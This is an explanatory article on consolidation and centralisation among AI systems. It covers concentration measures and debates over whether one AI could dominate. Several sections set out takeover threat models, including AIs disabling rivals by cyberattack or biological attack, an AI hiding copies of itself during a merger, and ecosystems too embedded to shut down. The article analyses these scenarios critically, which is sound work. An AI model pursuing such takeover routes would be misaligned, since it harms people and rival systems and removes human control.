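# Consolidation and centralisation in ecosystems of interacting AI systems

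## What consolidation and centralisation mean, and how they are measured

An ecosystem of AI systems is a set of AI systems, together with their developers and users, that affect one another's behaviour, development or use. AI systems increasingly work on other AI systems. A program that runs on a large language model (a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) may search another program's code for faults, write the text on which a developer trains the next model, or split a job into parts and hand them out. The question is whether such relations tend to leave the other systems dependent on one or a few.

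Consolidation is a fall in the number of distinct systems that do most of the work. Centralisation happens when control, maintenance or communication comes to run through fewer systems, regardless of how many are in use. Either change could lead to a dominant system, which is one that the others cannot displace and on whose decisions or services they depend.

### What counts as one system

All of these definitions depend on counting systems, which is difficult. A model is a set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer is the organisation that trains or adapts a model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model plus a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that runs a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome, and the scaffold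 gives the model its tools, memory and other services. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context (the instructions and results it works from).

Suppose a software company buys a coding assistant and an engineer asks it for a new payment page. An orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results, splits the job into six pieces. Six subagents, each an agent that works on a part the orchestrator has assigned, write the code. A reviewer agent then reads the result and approves it or sends it back. The number of AI systems involved depends on what is counted. There are eight running instances, but only three agent designs if the subagents all share one. If everything runs on the same base model, there is one model and one developer behind it. If the company instead buys its reviewer from a second firm, which made it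 by further training the same base model, there are two developers and two models, but still one base model.

The right count depends on the purpose. If the concern is a price rise or a loss of access, the number of developers matters. If it is a blind spot that the model acquired in training, the number of base models matters, and the company's independent reviewer may share the blind spot despite coming from a different supplier. If it is an overly broad permission, the number of agent designs matters, because the permission is part of the design. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can start many instances from one specification, which it cannot do with human workers, so a single flaw appears identically in all of them.

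The example fits coding better than most other work. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of industry representatives and found that, in mid-2026, commercial coding tools started worker agents in this way, while organisations in other fields had several agents but rarely connected them deliberately. Customer-facing services often had only one active agent at a time.

Even counting developers requires deciding which organisations to treat as one. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships between AI organisations from public documents, and had to decide whether Google DeepMind, Google and Alphabet are one actor or three. They merged them for their analysis but kept the names separate in the released data, since other users might want to distinguish Google's model laboratory from its cloud business. Their unfiltered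 records held 15,406 actor names. Merging the variants left about 9,700 actors, and dropping those that appeared fewer than three times left about 4,500.

### Repairing, upgrading and directing

Three relations between AI systems matter most here. One system can repair another by finding and fixing its faults, upgrade it by improving its code, training or parameters, or direct it by assigning its work and judging the result. Each can be a one-off service or create a lasting dependence. A practical test for dependence is to ask what would stop working if the provider withdrew, how soon, and who could take over.

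A repair is a one-off service if the fix keeps working without the agent that made it. For example, if one agent finds a hole in the code around another and an engineer accepts its patch, the repairing agent is no longer needed. Dependence begins when new faults keep appearing and nobody else can find them. If an outside system patches a company's agents every night, and neither the staff nor any rival product can do the job, the company's security starts to decline as soon as that system goes offline.

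Upgrading often gives the recipient something it keeps. Distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher), gives the student its own parameters, so it goes on working if the teacher's developer closes access. But a developer that needs fresh teacher outputs for each new version still depends on that access for the next one. There is a comparable trade among people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It describes a layer of intermediaries that repackage other developers' base models, for instance by quantising them (storing the parameters at lower precision so that the model needs less memory). A user who has downloaded the file needs nothing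 further from the intermediary, but will probably return to it if they want the next base model in the same convenient form.

When an orchestrator directs subagents, there is some dependence from the start, because a subagent does nothing without an assignment. How much depends on how easily the user can replace the orchestrator. If the task descriptions, logs and standards for judging work are in ordinary files, another orchestrator can use them. Replacement is harder if only the current orchestrator has the record of which subagent does what well, or if every subagent has been tuned to its way of giving instructions.

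Cen and colleagues make a similar distinction for relationships between organisations, with one label for provision (one actor supplies goods, services or access to another) and a separate label for one-sided dependency. They also note that when the links form a closed loop, no member is clearly upstream of the others. The same can happen between AI systems. If one system patches the software of the orchestrator that assigns its tasks, each has some control over the other, and it would be premature to call either dominant.

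### Consolidation without centralisation, and the reverse

Ten hospitals use ten different models to summarise patient records. Over a year, all ten switch to the same open-weight model, and each runs its own copy on its own machines. This is consolidation, because one model has replaced ten, and the hospitals now share that model's mistakes. It is not centralisation, because no messages pass between the hospitals and the developer cannot change the copies or switch them off.

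Another hospital keeps ten models from ten developers, one for each department, and adds an orchestrator. Staff used to go to the models directly, but now every request goes to the orchestrator, which picks a model and checks the answer. This is centralisation, because assignment and checking have moved to one place, and a fault there affects every department. There is no consolidation among the ten models, because they do the same amount of work as before.

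Consolidation and centralisation can also occur together. If all ten hospitals had moved to a model that its developer serves only from its own data centres, they would all be using the same model, and one organisation could withdraw it.

### Shares, the Herfindahl index and the effective number

Measuring consolidation starts with shares, which in most industries are shares of revenue or units sold. For free digital services, the usual measure is the share of users, according to *Before and after GDPR* (2021), an article on tracking in mobile apps. For AI systems, shares can also be based on other quantities, such as tasks completed, volume of text processed or downloads, each with its own distortions. Longpre and colleagues found that old models on Hugging Face receive many downloads from automated software that never meaningfully uses them. They therefore counted at most one download per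 user per day and, for their main trends, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. They still regard downloads as a proxy for use.

Once there are shares, the standard summary is the Herfindahl index, also known as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index or HHI. It is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

Here s₁ is the first system's share as a fraction of the whole, and N is the number of systems. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. If four systems do 50, 30, 15 and 5% of some kind of work, the squares are 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to an index of 0.365. The index would be 1 if one system did all the work, and 0.25 if four systems shared it equally.

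Ecologists call the same formula the Simpson index. *The emerging sectoral diversity of startup ecosystems* (2019) interprets it as the probability that two individuals drawn at random belong to the same species. In the example, there is a 36.5% chance that two tasks picked at random went to the same system. Competition authorities usually express shares in percentage points, so the index has a maximum of 10,000 and is 3,650 in the example. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which deals with mergers, a market above 1,800 points is highly concentrated and a change of more than 100 points is a significant increase. If the two smallest systems in the example merged, the index would rise by 150 points.

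The inverse of the index, 1/HHI, is the effective number of systems. This is the number of equally used systems that would give the same concentration. Here, four systems are available, but the effective number is 1/0.365, or about 2.7.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, weight the shares differently, using an effective number that is based on the entropy of the shares and gives small systems more weight. For the same four systems it would be about 3.1. The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the participants, however many there are, and runs from 0 when all shares are equal towards 1 when one participant has everything. It can rise even as concentration, measured by the Herfindahl index, falls. Two equal systems have a Gini of 0 and a Herfindahl-based effective number of 2. If they are replaced by three systems at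 30% each and seven that split the last 10% equally, the Gini rises to 0.6 and the effective number rises to about 3.7.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration among AI organisations is rising, and report that the Gini coefficient, the share of the top 10% and 1/HHI all trended roughly upward between December 2022 and June 2026. But a rising 1/HHI means that the HHI is falling, which indicates lower concentration. If the description of the trend is right, their evidence shows growing inequality in a growing field, which is a weaker finding than a fall in the number of organisations with significant shares.

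If all four systems in the example are adaptations of one base model, the systems' shares and the index of 0.365 stay the same. But grouping the work by base model gives one share of 100%, an index of 1 and an effective number of 1.

| Grouping | Shares (%) | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate systems | 50, 30, 15, 5 | 0.365 | 2.7 |
| The two smallest merge | 50, 30, 20 | 0.380 | 2.6 |
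| The 50% and 15% systems share a base model | 65, 30, 5 | 0.515 | 1.9 |
| All four share a base model | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The formula takes the categories as given and does not account for how they are related. *The emerging sectoral diversity of startup ecosystems* notes the same limitation for business sectors, which branch from one another like a tree. For AI models, Longpre and colleagues sometimes trace each download of an adapted model back to its base model and credit the base model's developer, a method they call recursive model attribution. They consider counting with or without this method valid, under different assumptions.

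That seems right, because neither figure shows how a shared base affects the systems built on it. Four adaptations of one model might fail on the same cases (correlated errors), or further training might have made them behave quite differently, and only testing can show which. The figures also don't show whether the base is an open-weight model that its developer can no longer withdraw or a hosted service that its provider could cut off for all four at once.

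### Position in a network

Centralisation needs a different kind of measure, because control can shift while shares stay the same. In the example of the hospital with ten models and an orchestrator, if each model does a tenth of the work, the index is 0.1 and the effective number is 10, which suggests little consolidation. But a diagram with the systems as points and their exchanges as lines is a star with the orchestrator in the middle. Network centrality is the general name for measures of how important a point's position is. The simplest is degree, the number of links a point has, which is ten for the orchestrator and one for each model. Betweenness reflects how often a point lies on the shortest path between two others. Every path from one model to another runs through the orchestrator, so its betweenness is as high as it can be and each model's is zero.

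In larger networks, the measures give different rankings. Across the main relationships that Cen and colleagues collected, Google came first by degree and betweenness. OpenAI came first by PageRank, which gives a point more weight when other well-connected points link to it. NVIDIA, the chip designer, had the most organisations one or two steps downstream. When Cen and colleagues used a method called SpringRank to rank suppliers by how far upstream they were, the top places went to the chip manufacturer TSMC and a group of chip and computing firms absent from the other lists. A claim that a firm is "most central" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the measure. These rankings also lean towards model developers, because the search for documents began from a list of 36 of them.

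A high centrality score doesn't prove dominance either, because centrality measures only the current links. An orchestrator that everything passes through gets the same score whether the hospital could replace it in an afternoon or could never replace it.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether AI ecosystems are moving towards dominant systems. Philosophical argument can show which assumptions would have to hold for one system to end up in control, and whether that conclusion follows from them, but not whether the assumptions are true. Formal models replace the assumptions with rates and quantities, so that researchers can calculate how fast a lead would grow or shrink, but the results are only as reliable as the rates used. Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, though usually too late to help with the decision they were meant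 to inform.

Controlled experiments can establish cause. Hodel and West divided a fixed amount of training text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, then retrained the copies on their pooled outputs for ten rounds. Because they kept the total amount of text, the type of model and the computing budget the same, they could attribute differences in performance to how the text was divided. Such control requires a less realistic setting. Their main runs used models of about 125 million parameters, and they say an experiment at the scale of commercial systems is infeasible.

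Unlike experiments of this sort, market data describe systems that people actually use. But they seldom show why a share rose, and the most informative facts may be private. Cen and colleagues work from public documents and warn that confidential deals are missing. They also weight organisations by the number of documented relationships, and expect that weighting by revenue would show higher concentration.

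Incident reports can show that something is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported and because striking ones are reported many times. In Cen and colleagues' dataset, OpenAI's July 2026 security incident, in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, appears in 35 documents from 18 publishers, while about 80% of the relationships appear in only one document.

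## Arguments for and against a single dominant AI system

The most extreme outcome for an ecosystem of AI systems is that one of them ends up in control of everything. This is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and has effective control over the major features of its world. A sufficiently powerful world government would also qualify. Bostrom adds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one might solve coordination problems that many independent powers cannot.

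A decisive strategic advantage, also Bostrom's term, is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The holder might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, so a singleton may not follow. Both terms imply far more power than "dominant system" does. An orchestrator that a hospital cannot replace is dominant in that hospital, even though it is nowhere near able to dominate the world.

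The argument that a single AI system will become dominant depends on four claims: one system gets ahead, its lead grows large enough to defeat the others, the system or its owner uses that lead, and the resulting position lasts. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. Someone can therefore think each claim is more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

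### Whether one project would get ahead

Some AI project will always be ahead, but its chance of dominating depends on whether its progress stays in-house or spreads to everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008.

Yudkowsky expected progress to be local. Once an AI could redesign itself, each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and one small project could overtake the rest of the world very quickly. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced disproportionately large gains in ability. Hanson expected progress to be spread across many projects, because he thought intelligence depends on a great many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and no single project can produce more than a small part of them. Farming and industry both made the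 economy grow much faster, but neither let a single farm or factory dominate, because others traded for the new methods or copied them. Yudkowsky replied that AIs with different designs might find it hard to exchange parts of their minds, so a leader would lose little by working alone.

*Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts disagreements about a single dominant AI by their assumptions, treats whether one project pulls far ahead as a question of what is most profitable. If a project earns most by selling each advance as soon as it works, anyone with money can buy it, and several projects stay near the front. If the advances are worth more when used inside the project, the leader may keep them to itself. It could eventually stop maximising its income and use its AI only to improve the AI, which might give it a lead that no rival can overcome.

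It is hard for a leading AI developer to keep its advances to itself for long. Rivals who know that a method works can often rediscover it faster than the leader can find new ones. The leader may also benefit most from renting out its AI, and customers can then use that AI to build competitors. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of the leader's model, though this can leave them dependent on the leader for each new version.

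Events since 2008 fit Hanson's picture better in one respect, because several companies now build models of similar ability using similar methods. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Millidge (2026) points out in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the singleton view also predicts a close race before the decisive moment. He calls a future with one AI in control "monotheism" and a long period with many AIs of roughly equal power "polytheism". He thinks polytheism is more likely, and most of the objections below are his.

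The engineer K. Eric Drexler rejects the assumption, largely shared by Yudkowsky and Hanson, that whatever got ahead would be a single agent with its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources and then stop. One translates, another designs circuits, another tests software. Developing AI is also a set of tasks, so services can take over more and more of it, and the field can speed up without any one system improving itself. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, while people choose the tasks.

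If Drexler is right, there may be no leader of the kind the chain requires. The main difficulty with his view is that people often want a system to pursue a long project without being told each step, and connecting enough services under one planner creates something close to an agent. Commercial coding tools already combine bounded subagents with an orchestrator that pursues the whole job.

Drexler's picture also allows for heavy dependence on one system, so an argument against a singleton is not automatically an argument against centralisation. Suppose a thousand separate services do the world's work, and one service is much better than any other at upgrading them. No single agent rules, but if the upgrading service goes offline and nobody can replace it, all the others stop improving.

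### Whether the lead could become decisive

A small lead could become a large one if AI improves itself quickly enough. According to Millidge, self-improvement must double the leader's capability in much less time than the gap to its closest rival. He notes that training a successor model commonly takes three to six months. A project six months ahead would then complete one or two rounds of self-improvement before its rival started the same process. If both then improved at the same rate, the lead would stay at about six months.

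In his early work, Yudkowsky assumed doubling times of seconds to hours because he expected an AI to think at roughly the speed of a computer chip, which performs billions of operations a second. Millidge replies that a single step of thought in a current model takes an enormous number of operations. These models produce at most a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and the largest are slower.

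He also doubts that each gain in intelligence would lead to an equal or larger one. If returns are sublinear, meaning that improving the AI speeds up its progress less than proportionally, the process slows down and rivals can catch up. His main evidence is the scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training resources and a model's prediction error. To get the same improvement again, a developer has to multiply the resources each time. He adds that training methods have become more efficient by a roughly steady percentage each year while the field was growing fast, so keeping up that pace may have taken ever more researchers.

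This evidence is indirect, as Millidge acknowledges. It measures prediction error rather than usefulness, and a small fall in error may be enough to let a model finish a research task it couldn't finish before. Some cases also point the other way, such as Moore's law. Computing power grew exponentially for decades, and Millidge doubts that hardware companies' spending and staff did so throughout. Formal growth models treat this question more exactly, but they depend on the same missing number: how much more research a better AI researcher gets done.

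Hardware is a separate limit. However good its ideas, an AI would need chips, electricity and buildings to train a larger successor, and these take months or years to obtain. Millidge describes two possible ways around this. An AI might learn new skills while it works, as people do, without anyone training a new model. And if part of its ability comes from the software around the model, it could rewrite that software at the speed of ordinary programming. He expects both to speed up improvement but does not know how far either could go.

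Even a large advantage in computing power might not be decisive. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sets a demanding standard for a decisive strategic advantage, requiring an effective countermeasure to every possible move by the opponents. To meet this standard, an AI has to predict what its rivals will do, and many prediction problems become exponentially harder as they grow. If a rival has ten options at each step, looking one step further ahead takes ten times the computing power, so an AI with a thousand times its rival's computing power could look only three steps further. It would also have to defend against accidents and changes in the environment, which are no easier to foresee.

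The calculation applies to exhaustive search, and a better algorithm might not need to examine every option. Takahashi also recognises that an AI that gains a temporary advantage by chance might make it permanent before the others recover. But he assumes from the start that inventions spread after a certain time and that imbalances of power even out, which is much of what Yudkowsky would dispute.

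### Kokotajlo's argument from a slow takeoff

The objections so far mostly target a sudden jump by one AI. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive lead could arise without one, in a "soft takeoff" where AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. At some points in the industrial era, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have conquered the world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology projects today, and a leader could extend its lead by using everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret.

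*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* corrects a mistake in Kokotajlo's earlier argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a field produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If the whole field then speeds up tenfold, its rivals can match those 300 ideas in about four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. At the old speed, that would have been a 30-year lead, so the speed-up brings the leader no closer to domination.

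Whether the leader can reach that point depends on how much of the progress it makes itself. Kokotajlo considers a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public sources. In the example, with the field at ten times its old speed, it would add 100 secret ideas a year and need another 27 years to reach 3,000. At a hundred times the old speed, it would need 2.7 years. Both figures assume that nothing leaks and that rivals keep no secrets, so the real times would be longer.

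Kokotajlo concludes that his original argument was wrong and that leads tend to shrink automatically when many projects share in the progress. He still defends parts of the conclusion. If a single company did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thinks that would probably be enough. The leader might also attract the best staff and the most investment, or lobby for rules that hold its competitors back. And a company need not defeat a government in a war if it can take control through lobbying and other political means. The remaining argument is about market share, and it is much stronger in a field that has already consolidated than in one with many comparable projects.

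### Whether the leader would use its advantage

States with a large military advantage have not always tried to take over the world. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the Soviet Union. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that an AI would have fewer reasons to hold back. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, goes through his reasons. People are often satisfied with limited gains, follow rules that don't maximise anything, are unsure of the consequences and struggle to coordinate. An AI might have none of these limitations. Wu objects that an AI with several objectives may not find world control the best way to serve them. Wu adds that rivals only need enough power to block a takeover, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to carry one out.

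Millidge considers how a leading AI could stop its rivals and how long each method would take. Winning political influence and then banning competitors would take years, because elections are years apart. Earning enough money to buy up all the computing power or hire away every rival's staff would probably also take longer than the leader's head start. A biological attack on the staff of other projects might take weeks to months, though the defenders would have AI nearly as good as the attacker's. A cyberattack would be the fastest method, and could delete a rival's models or, less visibly, introduce small errors that spoil its training.

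In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to calculate how likely it is that one AI ends up alone, given that at least one AI seeks power and can plan strategically. In their simplest model, two AIs go through the same development process, called takeoff, but one starts earlier. This leader begins preparing an attack as soon as its takeoff ends, and the other AI begins preparing a defence as soon as its own takeoff ends. If the attack is ready before the defence, it permanently disables the other AI; otherwise it fails.

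Let *L* be the lag between the two starts, *A* the time an attack takes to prepare, *D* the time a defence takes and *T* the length of takeoff. The attack is ready at *T* + *A*, and the defence at *L* + *T* + *D*. Since *T* appears on both sides, it drops out, and the leader wins if

*A* < *L* + *D*

The length of takeoff has no effect in this model. The defender also has to make up for its late start, so if attack and defence take equally long, the leader wins however short the lag.

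Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to the possible orderings. In one example, the lag is probably months, while attack and defence take days. They give a 90% chance that the lag is the longest of the three times and a 2% chance that the defence time is. The leader wins in both cases, so the chance that one AI ends up alone is at least 92%. In the other 8%, attack takes longest and the result depends on the exact numbers. Nearly all of the 92% comes from the belief that rivals are months apart and attacks take days.

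They also show how to use a probability distribution for each time. The table gives four cases, with all times in the same unit. The first and last are their examples. The middle two apply the same formula to the last example, changing only the average lag.

| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Chance that one AI ends up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | almost 100% |
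| 39 | 30 | 3 | 99.7% |
| 27 | 30 | 3 | 50% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 0.3% |

Changing the lag from 15 to 39 moves the result from nearly impossible to nearly certain. The model can help identify which beliefs matter, but its output is only as reliable as a guess about how far apart two future AI projects will be.

How long attack and defence would take is just as uncertain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that cyberattackers have the advantage, at least when both sides spend little. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has found and fixed the one the attacker will use. If the defender finds and fixes 95 of them, an attacker who knows only one flaw has a 5% chance of getting in. Cheap and thorough repair therefore favours defence, so the ability of AI systems to fix one another's faults matters here. Millidge thinks cyber conflict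 generally favours defence, although he suspects that a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very good at attack. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI can breach a real company's defences, but permanently disabling every serious competitor would be a much larger task.

The simple model also makes the leader attack automatically. In a more elaborate version, the leader compares the expected value of attacking with that of leaving its rival alone:

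*p* × (value of winning) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failing) > (value of not attacking)

Here *p* is the leader's own estimate of its chance of success. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader, not attacking 50 and failing 0. The leader attacks if *p* is above 50%. If retaliation or the loss of trade lowers the value of failing to −100, it attacks only if *p* is above 75%. But if not attacking is worth only 10, because it means sharing the world with a rival, and failing is worth 0, the leader attacks if *p* is above 10%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think winning would usually be worth far more than the alternatives, so they expect leaders to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

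Two further changes make an attack less likely. First, an AI that doesn't know whether it is the leader has to consider that another may strike first, which makes defence more attractive. Second, if there are more AIs, the attacker has to defeat all of them. With an independent 90% chance against each rival, its chance of defeating all five is 59%, and all ten, 35%. But if the ten rivals are adaptations of one base model and run on similar software, one flaw may expose them all, and the chance could be close to 90% again. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the related point that an attack takes longer to prepare when the targets have different weaknesses. Consolidation could thus make a later takeover easier, even if many separate systems remain in use.

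All the main versions of the model assume that there is one round of conflict, that attacks either succeed completely or fail completely, and that the AIs can't bargain. The model also leaves out people, who might refuse to build power-seeking AIs or might detect and disable them. The 92% therefore follows from one set of illustrative beliefs in a world where such AIs are already competing and nobody else can intervene. It is not an estimate of how likely the world is to end up with a single AI.

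### Whether the position would last

A leading AI that can't defeat its rivals immediately might still outgrow them, because more resources allow faster growth, which brings more resources. Large human organisations eventually stall because their members pursue their own interests and information travels slowly between them. Millidge expects both problems to be smaller for AIs, since the parts of one AI could share its goals and exchange data far faster than people can talk. A leading AI could then keep growing long after a company or an empire would have stalled.

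Millidge argues that the other AIs would see one AI's dominance coming and join forces against it, as weaker players do against the leader in strategy games with several human players. Suppose that four AIs have 30, 25, 25 and 20% of the available power. The leader can beat any one of the others but not any two together. It needs more than half of the power to be safe from all three, and its rivals have good reason to act before it gets there. Millidge expects a fairly stable oligopoly, unless growth is so fast that a coalition has no time to form.

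Coalitions also have difficulties. Each member would rather the others did the work of opposing the leader. If the members pool their research, they have to keep it secret from the leader, which is harder for three organisations than for one. They may also be unable to make binding promises to one another, although some writers think advanced AIs could solve this by merging. *Paths to singleton* adds that agents could jointly punish anyone who seizes resources by force, but that this fails if the aggressor gains enough to protect itself before the others punish it.

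*Paths to singleton* treats a singleton as stable because, once established, it would have both the motive and the means to suppress new rivals. This follows almost directly from Bostrom's definition, under which an agency that could not prevent threats to its supremacy would not be a singleton. Whether any real system could meet that definition for long is an open question.

A group of AI systems could also become permanent without any of them dominating the rest. In Takahashi's ecosystem scenario, AIs stop improving before any gains a decisive strategic advantage. Because they are useful, they spread into almost every kind of work and come to rely on people and on one another. Nobody can then shut down the network, just as nobody can shut down the internet or the power grid today, and its overall behaviour may be impossible to predict.

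Even without a singleton, people could lose control of an AI ecosystem if shutting it down would do too much harm. Engineers disconnect parts of a power grid in emergencies, but society can't manage without the whole grid for long. The same would hold for an AI ecosystem, and the damage from a shutdown would depend on how the ecosystem was built. If hospitals, banks and water companies each had a substitute for every AI they used, operators could remove a faulty system without much harm. If all of them relied on one orchestrator or one repair service, that system would be dominant even though it had defeated no rivals and might have no goals of its own.

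### Whether several systems would be safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer an outcome with several AIs. If each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's goals, a single AI in control would also have a 10% chance of being aligned. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would be aligned, and people might survive by forming a coalition with them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could also be casualties of a long war between AIs.

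The comparison depends on each AI being aligned or misaligned independently of the others. If all of them descend from the same base model, or if their developers use the same training method, they may all have the same defect, in which case a thousand AIs would be little safer than one. Millidge worries that competition might gradually push even well-aligned AIs to devote fewer resources to human welfare and more to growth, or let less scrupulous AIs replace them. But he also thinks that a world with many AIs gives developers a chance to learn from early failures, which a single irreversible takeover would not.

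### What argument alone cannot settle

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, like Millidge, compare the leading system's head start over its rivals with the time it needs to defeat them. They differ from him mainly in their estimates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect rivals to be months apart and attacks to take days, so they conclude that the leader would win. Millidge also expects gaps of months, but he thinks most routes to domination would take at least as long, so the leader would probably fail. He regards his evidence as weak and calls confident predictions foolhardy.

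Reasoning about rational agents cannot establish how long an attack takes, how quickly AI systems can repair the flaws it would exploit, or how much one generation of AI speeds up work on the next. These depend on particular technologies and can change from year to year. Argument also cannot establish how many rivals there will be or how much they will have in common, which depends partly on what developers, customers and governments choose to do.

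## Arguments that AI systems would merge or accept a common authority

One AI could also gain control because the others agreed to it, without the decisive strategic advantage it would need to defeat them. Several AIs might merge by handing everything they control to a single successor. Or they might stay separate and accept a common authority with the power to restrain any of them.

### Wei Dai's argument for merging

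The computer engineer Wei Dai made the case for mergers in a mailing list post, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), which starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of this but take on higher agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own interests instead of the owners'.

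Dai thinks two AIs could avoid most of these costs. They would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and assets to it. In decision theory, a utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. If the two AIs have utility functions U_A and U_B, the successor maximises

U = *w* × U_A + (1 − *w*) × U_B

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Each of the original AIs has to check only once, during construction, that the successor will pursue this goal. Afterwards there are no managers or staff to supervise. Dai expects the check to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs.

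If merging is better than trading for two AIs, it may also be better for the merged AI and a third. Dai therefore suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. He adds that AIs that cannot build a joint successor might instead rewrite their own goals to match, with a trusted third party checking that each has done so. In that case, merging could stop once only two groups remain, because there would be no third party to check them.

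### A worked example

Whether two AIs would gain from a merger depends on what they would get without one. Suppose that A and B control 100 units of resources between them. A war would destroy 51 units, the winner would take the other 49, and the loser would get nothing. A has a 5 in 7 chance of winning. Each AI values resources at the square root of the amount, so additional units matter less and less, and 49 units are worth 7. The expected value of war is

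A: 5/7 × 7 = 5

B: 2/7 × 7 = 2

Merging destroys nothing. System A prefers it to war if the successor devotes more than 25 units to A's goals, because the square root of 25 is 5, and system B prefers it if more than 4 units go to B's goals. Both therefore prefer war less than any split that gives A between 25 and 96 units, and they only have to agree on which split to use.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard rule for such cases in 1950. It picks the split that maximises the product of the two gains over having no deal. If A's goals get *x* units, the product is

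(√*x* − 5) × (√(100 − *x*) − 2)

This is largest when *x* is 64. A then gets a value of 8 and B gets 6, so their gains are 3 and 4. The successor chooses this split only if the weight on A's goals is 4/7, or about 0.57. The table shows how the terms change with A's chance of winning.

| A's chance of winning a war | Value without a deal (A, B) | Units for A's goals | Weight on A's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
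| 1/2 | 3.5, 3.5 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 5/7 | 5, 2 | 64 | 0.57 |
| 6/7 | 6, 1 | 73 | 0.62 |

The weights reflect only power. An AI that never intends to fight can get better terms by looking dangerous, so both AIs might waste resources on weapons before they negotiate. People's interests count only if one of the AIs already cares about them, or if people hold something the AIs need.

The two AIs might also fail to agree. A would get about 71 units under a rule that gives both the same gain, but 64 under Nash's rule, so they would prefer different rules. Overconfidence could rule out any deal. If a war would destroy only 19 units and each AI thought it had an 8 in 9 chance of winning, each would demand at least 64 of the 100 units.

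Some goals don't allow a compromise of this kind. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn at least 60% into staples. Each regards anything less as complete failure. A successor that weighted both goals equally would pursue only the one more likely to succeed, even if the difference were tiny, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. The two could instead draw lots and build a successor with the winner's goal, but this works only if the loser cannot back out.

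### What a merger requires

A merger needs credible commitment. Suppose A and B agree to draw lots instead of fighting the war, with A keeping its 5 in 7 chance of winning. If nothing binds A to the result, it can lose the draw and start the war anyway. B would then have to win both the draw and the war, which lowers its chance of coming out ahead from 29% to 8%, so B has little reason to accept the draw.

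The AIs also have to be able to verify the handover. They could build the successor at a site they both monitor, and could transfer their assets in small matching steps so that neither gains much by stopping halfway. Because software is easy to copy, each would still need some assurance that the other had not hidden a copy of itself and enough computing power to run it.

Both conditions are easier to meet if the AIs can inspect each other's goals, and the merger itself requires this, because otherwise they cannot set the weights or check the successor. Dai's original proposal is easiest to picture with AIs that have an explicit utility function in their code. Current models are neural networks, and nobody can identify the parameters that hold a model's goals or be sure that it has stable ones. A model's own account of its goals may also be wrong. If other AIs cannot read its goals, they will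 find it hard to trust its promises or any successor it helps to train. Neural networks may therefore meet none of the conditions.

Developers already merge models by averaging their parameters, usually when the models descend from the same base model. This can combine the models' skills, but it does not necessarily average their goals, and developers cannot tell from the averaging what the merged model will pursue.

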